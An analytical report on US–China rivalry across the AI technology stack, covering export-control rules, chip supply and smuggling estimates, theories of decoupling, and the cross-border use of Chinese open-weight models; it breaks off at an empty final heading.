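# Will global AI infrastructure split into rival US-led and China-led technology stacks?

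## Theories, forecasts and rules: why a split is expected

The layers of the AI stack are raw materials and energy, chips, data centres, cloud services, models, and the applications and devices that people use. American and Chinese companies compete at almost every layer, and since about 2018 executives, scholars and politicians have predicted that the stack will split into a US-led system and a China-led one. Export restrictions by both governments have given them reasons to expect this. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and China has restricted exports of minerals that electronics makers everywhere need. But the two sides still trade, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run many of the best Chinese models.

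Whether the stack has split depends on the layer and on whether one is asking who makes the product, who may use it, or who does use it. The answers often differ. For example, a Chinese developer that US rules barred from buying Nvidia's best chips could lawfully rent them in a Malaysian data centre until November 2026.

### The layers and who leads at each

In August 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group published *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which makes comparisons across eight layers of the stack, with applications and services at the top. The table shows Rhodium's verdicts on the lower seven. Rhodium uses "G7+" to mean the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

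| Layer | Verdict | One measure behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China leads | By 2030 China will have spare power for data centres equivalent to 280 GW of US hardware, over twice the projected US figure |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | Taiwan's TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity below 7 nanometres as Huawei and SMIC have at 7 |
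| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | US firms outspent Chinese firms on AI data centres by 10 to 1 in 2025 |
| AI models | Parity | Chinese models have trailed the best US ones by 3 to 14 months since 2023 |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | Huawei and ZTE have about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China had 47% of smartphone exports in 2023 |

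The layers affect one another. Huawei's flagship AI server system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so if Chinese chips fill the data centres, China's 280 GW will provide only as much computing power as roughly 110 GW would with Nvidia's system. Rhodium's assessment of "parity" in models counts adoption as well as performance, and the Chinese models are behind on performance.

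Rhodium builds its scores from market shares, which mostly measure who makes things, and it compares China with a coalition. The United States on its own would look much weaker in chips, because it depends on foreign factories and on single suppliers of tools and materials in Asia and Europe. Rhodium considers China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole stack. A "US-led" system therefore depends on several governments agreeing to maintain it.

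### Bratton's Hemispherical Stacks

Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, gave the idea of geopolitical "stacks" much of its vocabulary. His 2016 book *The Stack* describes planetary computation as an accidental megastructure with six layers. Earth supplies minerals and energy, Cloud holds the platforms, and City is the built environment the platforms run through. Address covers the systems that identify people and things, Interface is what people see and touch, and User is the person or thing that acts through it. The layers depend on one another, but different actors can occupy each one without breaking the whole.

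*Hemispherical Stacks*, by Bratton, Chen and Likavčan, extends this to world politics. It argues that cloud platforms now do work that states used to reserve for themselves, such as establishing identity, drawing maps and issuing currency. Because states have always gathered information about their societies, they take on these new capabilities instead of withering away, and so "States are morphing into cloud platforms." Each power then wants its own minerals, logistics, clouds and address systems. The paper therefore concludes that the shift to multipolar politics and the segmentation of computation are one phenomenon.

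Bratton and his co-writers already count four stacks, belonging to the United States, China, India and the Gulf, and allow that Europe may have a fifth, though their theory is often taken to predict only two blocs. A clean division between the United States and China would count against it almost as much as no division at all.

The claim cannot be tested if multipolarity and segmentation are the same thing by definition, because no observation could separate them. Testing it requires measuring the two separately and looking for cases where one changes without the other. India or the Gulf states, for instance, might follow more independent foreign policies while their AI continues to run on American chips. Some evidence of this kind already exists. Rhodium Group finds that the United States is the only country now able to supply AI computing infrastructure to the world at scale, which leaves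 little room at the chip layer for a separate Gulf or Indian stack. Mixed systems are a second difficulty. A country that runs Chinese models on American chips over Huawei's network fits Bratton's six-layer scheme, since different actors may hold different layers, but it does not belong to any hemisphere.

The project's contributors write scenario fictions, which are short, deliberately impersonal accounts of how institutions and supply chains might change. Bratton and colleagues call them "provocations, not prescriptions". They carry no probabilities or deadlines, so events cannot refute them as they can a forecast. They help widen the range of outcomes people consider, but they are not evidence that any of those outcomes is likely.

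### Hubs, chokepoints and substitutes

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), offers a mechanism that is easier to check. It starts with how networks grow. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. New nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many ties. Many services become more valuable as more people use them, and firms at the centre learn faster than firms at the edge. These effects concentrate traffic in a few hubs, most of them in rich countries and above all in the United States. Businesses build hubs because they are efficient, but the hubs also give governments leverage that nobody planned.

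A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do so, it needs laws and agencies that can compel the firms involved, as well as the hub on its territory. In their case study of financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both watch the SWIFT network and expel banks from it. In their internet case study, Washington could only watch, because it had no domestic institutions for ordering other countries off the network.

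Ordinary customers stay with a hub even when they resent it, because a rival has to persuade many users to move at once. Once a government has used its chokepoint, though, the target must also consider the risk of being cut off again, and a slower, more expensive domestic product can become worth buying. A state can also order many users to switch together. According to Rhodium Group, Beijing reportedly told Chinese telecoms operators to reserve at least 70% of their 4G equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE, and more than 90% for 5G. The two firms then used this protected home market as a base for selling abroad.

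AI chips fit the theory closely. Nvidia designs its chips in California with software from a handful of suppliers. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines from firms such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung hold about 85% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, and the American firm Micron holds the rest. Much of this chain lies outside the United States, but the US government applies export controls there through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

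That reach makes the chokepoint effective. Since 2020 Chinese designers have progressively lost access to foreign factories for controlled AI chips, and the United States now also bans sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Export paperwork also gives the United States a panopticon. Under a January 2026 rule, an exporter that wants to sell certain chips to China must give the US government a list of remote users with links to China or seven other jurisdictions.

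China has responded by replacing foreign technology with its own, again as the theory would predict. Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have built some capacity to make 7-nanometre chips. The memory maker CXMT aims to mass-produce an older generation of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, but has yet to prove that it can. A $47.5 billion state fund supports the wider effort. Rhodium judges that Beijing's long-term aim is to stop depending on toolmakers in US-aligned countries altogether.

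China's counterpart to the American rule covers rare earths. China refines nearly all the world's dysprosium and terbium, two elements found in nearly all the high-strength magnets used in motors, robots and chipmaking tools. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that companies anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to trade a foreign-made magnet, or a product derived from one, if as little as 0.1% of its content was Chinese dysprosium or terbium. Like the American rule, the measure would apply to goods that other countries make and sell to each other. China then postponed it for a year as part of a trade truce.

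Customers reacted much as China had. After the announcement, one in three companies that answered a survey by the EU Chamber of Commerce in China were looking to source elsewhere, according to The Signal's *An age of coercion* (2026). Farrell's *The Weaponized World Economy* had already described the US–China "framework deal" of June 2025 as the moment when Americans began to learn what it is like to be the target of economic coercion.

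Still, a country that wants to replace its rival's supplies may not be able to do so for years. Rhodium cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to bring into production. In the meantime, each side can hurt the other, which can lead to a truce as easily as a split.

### Forecasts and rules since 2018

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the best-known early forecast. In September 2018 he told a private audience in San Francisco that the internet would most likely split into a Chinese-led one and an American-led one. A year later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned the General Assembly of a "Great Fracture", in which the two largest economies would build rival worlds with their own currencies, trade rules, internet and AI capacities. He hoped to prevent this, so his speech is a poor guide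 to how likely he thought it was. Neither man distinguished between layers of the technology stack. The expectation of a split was far from universal, even among scholars of economic coercion. Farrell and Newman's *Chained to Globalization*, published in December 2019, was subtitled "Why It's Too Late to Decouple".

Later rules made Schmidt's picture look more plausible, at least for chips. Before 2022, Western governments agreed on lists of sensitive goods by consensus and did not trade those controls away in negotiations, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, unilaterally imposed new ones. They covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking, according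 to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One aim was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI", in the words of CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Updates in 2023 and 2024 closed gaps and added companies to the blacklist.

In its last days, the Biden administration went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set up worldwide licensing for AI chips and sorted countries into three tiers, the closest Washington has come to an official map of a divided stack. A middle-tier country would have faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power based on an Nvidia chip), with an exception for small orders of up to about 1,700, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework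 and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The rule also controlled the trained parameters of certain advanced closed models.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and US allies. It then began to loosen the controls on China itself. President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip well ahead of anything Chinese firms made. Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* puts the H200 at 15,840 on the US government's performance scale, compared with 12,032 for Huawei's Ascend 910C.

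On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to about the H200's level. Sellers must show that American buyers will face no delay, may ship to China no more than half the volume they ship to US customers, and must have an independent US laboratory check the chips. The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese companies' facilities outside China, so a Chinese firm had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore.

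A US licence does not guarantee that Chinese firms can get the chips, because Beijing also decides what they may buy. When Trump made his announcement, Reuters noted that Chinese approval was still uncertain.

The House of Representatives moved in the other direction on 12 January, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government extend export controls to computing power that foreigners rent over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the month's signals as mixed, which seems fair.

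*Beyond Chips* (American Action Forum, 2026) reports that later in 2026 the administration extended controls to AI models, restricting foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced ones. According to Rhodium, Anthropic shut off one of them, Fable 5, for every user days after its launch, when the discovery of a way around its safeguards led to an export-control shutdown. A backlash from industry and from middle powers, many of them friendly to Washington, strengthened the case for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are downloaded. The search for substitutes had therefore spread from the target of US controls to some US customers.

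### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Renting had been legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, limits such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text, unusually, to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule's stated purpose, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

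The rule regulates transfers of chips, not contracts to rent computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers a covered chip, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A later change of use also requires a licence, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by importing chips for local customers and then using them to serve a Chinese one.

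"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 manages about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives Reuters' figure of 15,840, and the H100 has the same processing performance, as Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* notes. Hence:

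12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

That is under half of the small-order exception in the old Diffusion Rule, and tiny compared with the sites where leading companies train their models. Splitting a large contract among several small sites will do little to avoid the threshold, because data centres that share work over a network are counted together. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

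The rule's other main part now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Shipments to companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while shipments to a Malaysian competitor need one. According to Morrison Foerster, this exemption is part of the five-country requirement. The limit on serving Chinese customers is a separate control that applies worldwide.

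If Farrell and Newman are right, the five governments now have more reason to want a supplier outside US jurisdiction. They have few alternatives for now, since Chinese companies cannot yet supply AI infrastructure abroad in quantity. The rule may change, because the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The bureau has also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule.

Several bills would tighten export controls further. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to build location checks into controlled chips so that officials could detect smuggling. Its supporters were still pressing Congress to pass it in 2026. The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final text in December left it out. The January 2026 rule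 keeps part of the idea by requiring that sales to China not delay American orders. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop servicing restricted machines in Chinese chip factories. Congress was considering it in August 2026 for this year's defence bill. Rhodium expects that China could respond with new mineral restrictions.

None of the theories gives a timetable for a split. Farrell and Newman's mechanism helps explain why China pays for inferior chips and why European firms look for other magnet suppliers, but it doesn't predict how much worse a product buyers will accept, or for how long. That depends partly on technical progress, such as whether CXMT can produce high-bandwidth memory in volume. It also depends on politics, and US policy on selling AI chips to China reversed within a year.

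## Chip counts, trade records and supply models

Much of the public evidence on how fast China is replacing American chips comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates how many leading AI chips of each make exist, including those that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides these chips among owners, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and studies of large data centres. A second dataset uses customs records and domestic production to estimate which country the chips went to.

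To add different types of chips together, Epoch divides each chip's rated processing performance by that of an Nvidia H100. By this measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 H100s.

### Huawei's output beside Nvidia's

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. That is a quarter as many, but the average Nvidia chip this year is worth about 3.9 H100s and the average Ascend about 0.6. In H100-equivalents the totals are 880,000 and 23 million:

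880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Huawei reaches only 6% even at the extremes of the confidence intervals. The estimate of 1.5 million chips comes from adding up the memory Huawei can get from each source.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from China's CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 |
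| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Both versions of the 950 have about half the rated computing power of an H100, so the chips with foreign memory account for roughly two-fifths of the computing power that Huawei will add this year. Much of the 910C also comes from foreign factories. A teardown found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch's researchers expect that stockpile to run out this year. Huawei's recent growth therefore overstates what Chinese factories can produce by themselves.

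### Memory first, then manufacturing

For now, memory limits how many good chips Huawei can build. Huawei has therefore given the 950PR slower memory and aimed it at "prefill", the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt, because prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Generating the answer requires reading the model's parameters over and over, so Huawei reserves its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which handles that stage.

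Epoch AI also models a scenario in which Huawei builds chips only with Chinese HBM. In this scenario, the ratio of Nvidia's total computing power to Huawei's is the ratio of their usable HBM multiplied by the ratio of their computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The memory gap shrinks quickly because CXMT is expanding. The model assumes that CXMT will devote 100,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But Nvidia's chips improve so much that Huawei still ends up at about 1% of Nvidia's output.

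The second ratio depends largely on manufacturing. Huawei's partner SMIC fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre with its best mass-production process, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Chinese replacements probably won't arrive until after 2030. Huawei can use larger dies or put more of them in a package, but larger dies are more likely to contain defects. That is probably why the 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C had two of about 665.

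More memory alone would not raise Huawei's output to Nvidia's level. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could buy at home, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. On an optimistic forecast of Chinese memory production, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. These estimates depend on guesses about CXMT's yields and how much of its memory goes to Huawei. The guesses would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion, since Nvidia's output stays more than 20 times Huawei's through 2028 even at the edges of the confidence intervals.

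### What rated power leaves out

An H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed. A chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data, so memory bandwidth, networking and software also affect how much work it does.

Huawei looks somewhat better on memory bandwidth. Using only Chinese HBM, the total bandwidth of the chips it produces would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT sells for about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 for $40,000. At those prices, the two chips offer equal bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers more than three times as much arithmetic.

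Huawei is most competitive in networking. It already links 384 chips into one high-speed system and plans to link 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, but in Huawei's planned 8,192-chip system, data travelling between distant chips will cross shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this affects performance.

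CANN, the software that programs use to run on Huawei's chips, dates from 2018 and is still years behind Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. The leading AI companies have long pushed Nvidia's hardware to its limits, exposing faults in the compilers, memory management and communication between chips, which Nvidia's engineers then fix. CANN has had much less of this testing and repair. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

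Export controls may help Huawei by pushing Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, which gives its CANN software the demanding users it lacked. The effect is still small, and Chinese labs use Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

### Where the chips are

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, less than each of the largest American cloud companies. The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

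Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power, the low end about a fifth, and the high end more than half.

The researchers estimated the scale of smuggling in two ways. First, they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They scaled this total up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, they built on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the likely sales of each, which gave 700,000.

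The rough agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but both have weaknesses. The researchers based their detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for nearly nine-tenths of the diverted chips on their list. One is an alleged scheme by employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported tens of thousands more Nvidia chips than investigators could find in its data centres. Most of the allegations on the list had not been proved in court.

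Trade records also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Its comparison of Chinese and Taiwanese records is weaker evidence. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, but China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so legal trade through a third country would also produce a gap. Prices are better evidence, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost.

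Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed it was going on (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

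China's reliance on foreign chips extends well beyond AI. Epoch AI traced semiconductors through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to model a shock in Taiwan and a decoupling of the US and Chinese economies. It found China 2.7 times as exposed to such disruptions as the United States. Beijing so has good reason to want its own factories, but a sudden break before it has them would badly hurt its economy.

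### How Huawei can lead in China and trail the world

By April 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, measured by rated performance, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's official sales to China had stopped after the US began requiring licences in April 2025 for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. The US lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then limited H20 imports.

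This is compatible with Huawei making under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because the first figure is a share of Chinese supply and the second compares worldwide output. Huawei can lead the Chinese market, which Nvidia has mostly left, while producing little by world standards. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

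Smuggling also makes Huawei's lead at home less certain. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends in 2025, equivalent to roughly 600,000 H100s at most, if every one was a 910C. Epoch's median estimate for chips smuggled into China that year is 480,000, and Nvidia also sold some H20s legally before the April restriction. Huawei and Nvidia may have been about level in China if both legal and smuggled chips are counted.

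Chinese developers are moving away from US chips more slowly than official sales suggest. Domestic chips have replaced much of what Nvidia sold legally in China, but developers there still use smuggled Nvidia chips and rent others in foreign data centres.

### Selling access or enforcing the controls

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, models two possible US policies. In one, the Trump administration makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through the big US cloud firms. In the other, Washington enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdraws the licences for H200 exports. Rhodium models each policy with both slow and fast growth in Chinese chip production. The table shows the projected 2030 ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all computing power available to Chinese firms.

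| US policy | Slow growth in Chinese chips | Fast growth in Chinese chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Enforcement would quickly double the gap, from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. After that, the gap would depend mainly on Chinese factories.

If Chinese production grows at the same speed under either policy, enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. Critics of the controls expect it to grow faster under enforcement, because cutting off American chips gives China more reason to build its own. If they are completely right, and enforcement turns slow growth into fast growth, the American lead is 5 times under either policy. The United States would then have given up the revenue without gaining a larger lead, and China would own factories instead of renting American machines. The case for enforcement depends on the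 controls speeding up Chinese chipmaking by less than that. Rhodium's scenarios can't show how much the controls speed it up, because they assume the speed of Chinese growth.

Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House to produce a policy between these two. But the November rule on remote access has already had effects. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. They add that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

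### Do controls build China's stack?

Huang has become the best-known opponent of tighter controls. In his Senate statement, he said that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. According to Rhodium Group's summary, his camp argues more broadly that tighter controls would hasten Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent.

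On the other side, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked Washington in September not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He expects these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years (quoted in Global Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*). Both men have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell to China, and Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out.

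The supply evidence favours Amodei in the short run. Huawei is short of memory rather than customers, so the extra orders it would get if Nvidia were removed from the market would do little to help it grow. Chinese memory makers already can't meet demand from the country's chip designers, and controls on chipmaking tools and HBM also restrict the supplies Huawei would need to expand. The critics have a stronger case over a longer period, since guaranteed demand can pay for new factories and captive users can improve CANN.

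Nobody can observe how the Chinese chip industry would have developed without the controls of October 2022, but some of the progress that critics attribute to them would have happened anyway. The industrial plan *Made in China 2025* already aimed to replace foreign chips in 2015, and Huawei released CANN in 2018.

The H20 case is the closest thing to a test of Huang's argument. Washington loosened its controls, but Beijing refused to depend on American chips, which suggests that renewed sales would give the United States less leverage than Huang expects. The test is imperfect because China made that decision after almost three years of American restrictions, and it might have kept buying if it had never been cut off.

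### Slowing down together

Amodei wants controls on China partly so that American companies can slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI is now improving much faster because AI systems help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He proposes that developers give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the last step has become coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

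Rhodium Group argues that if the technology is dangerous enough to need limits on how fast it is developed, the United States can safely adopt them only if China slows down too. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by 3 to 14 months since 2023, so a one- or two-year pause by American companies alone would probably use up their lead.

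The same comparison raises doubt about the remedy, because Chinese developers have stayed within 14 months of the frontier despite the controls and with a small fraction of America's computing power. A wider gap in chips might therefore slow their models by much less than Amodei hopes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that pacing needs China's cooperation while proposing to hold China back.

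Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts part of that objection. He argues that China will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to seek a mutual deal by threatening to restrict trade. A threat to restrict chip sales would have force only while China was still getting American chips. It would be weak if Washington had already banned all sales or if China could make enough chips itself. A split in hardware would therefore weaken this route to an agreement, whichever government caused it.

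An agreement would also need a way to check how much computing power each side has. Separate hardware would make this harder in one respect, because American export paperwork and location checks on Nvidia chips would not cover a data centre full of Huawei's Ascend chips. But the size of a separate Chinese stack would depend on a few companies, above all SMIC and CXMT, and outsiders can already estimate Huawei's output from its memory supply. Smuggled chips are much harder to count, and the top of Epoch's range is more than five times the bottom. Inspectors might therefore find two separate stacks easier to verify than the present mix, in which perhaps a third of China's computing power arrived illegally.

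## Which AI models people use across the divide

A company in Ohio or Jakarta can download DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi, three families of Chinese open-weight models, and run them on Nvidia chips without a contract with anyone in China. If enough companies do so, the model layer will stay shared even if the hardware divides. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters and fills about 750 gigabytes of chip memory, so a single copy needs roughly ten Nvidia H100 chips. Firms that can't afford that can pay a host to run the model for about a sixth of the price of comparable closed models.

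In June 2026, Microsoft was considering a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4 for its office tool Copilot Cowork, as a cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Liang (2026), in *Microsoft considers DeepSeek as OpenAI costs mount*. Microsoft would have hosted the model itself, and Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft DeepSeek*, expected the idea to draw scrutiny from the Trump administration. The year before, Microsoft had banned its employees from using DeepSeek (Republic World, 2026). The two positions are compatible because DeepSeek's app sends what people type to servers in China, while a copy on Microsoft's servers need not.

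### Forks, papers and patents

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that US restrictions had pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They combined Chinese policy documents, a database of open-model releases, activity records from the code-sharing site GitHub, AI preprints, evidence of which companies their authors work for, and the full text of US patents.

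The GitHub part of the study counts forks, which are copies of a project that developers make in their own accounts, usually to use or change the code. It compares forks in the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export-control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Around these events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the series the study associates with China and by 0.012 in the US series. The gap was widest around the rules that directly restricted computing power.

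Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and the study's design cannot show causation. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last event, so some developers may have been copying code because a good new model had come out. The study also tracks projects unrelated to language models, which helps rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub as the explanation, but not another factor that boosted AI specifically.

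A bigger problem is that the study assigns forks to countries by time of day. It counts forks made in hours 0 to 17 as Chinese and later ones as American, which gives China 18 of the 24 hours. GitHub's public records are in Coordinated Universal Time. If the study did not convert them, its "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Covering more hours also tends to make the Chinese increase larger, because the study reports extra forks rather than percentages. The figure of 0.143 is therefore weak evidence about China specifically.

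Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of research papers for five model families (Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek) and assigned each paper to the country where most of its authors work. Researchers in China and the United States engaged with the Chinese models at broadly similar rates. Among papers with company authors, each country's firms modestly favored domestic models but used models from both countries.

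US patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suggest that lawyers and compliance departments keep the names of Chinese models out of the documents, so patents understate how much American companies use them. Publication delays could also explain part of the difference. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so most applications that drew on DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, could not have appeared before July 2026.

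### Downloads and tokens

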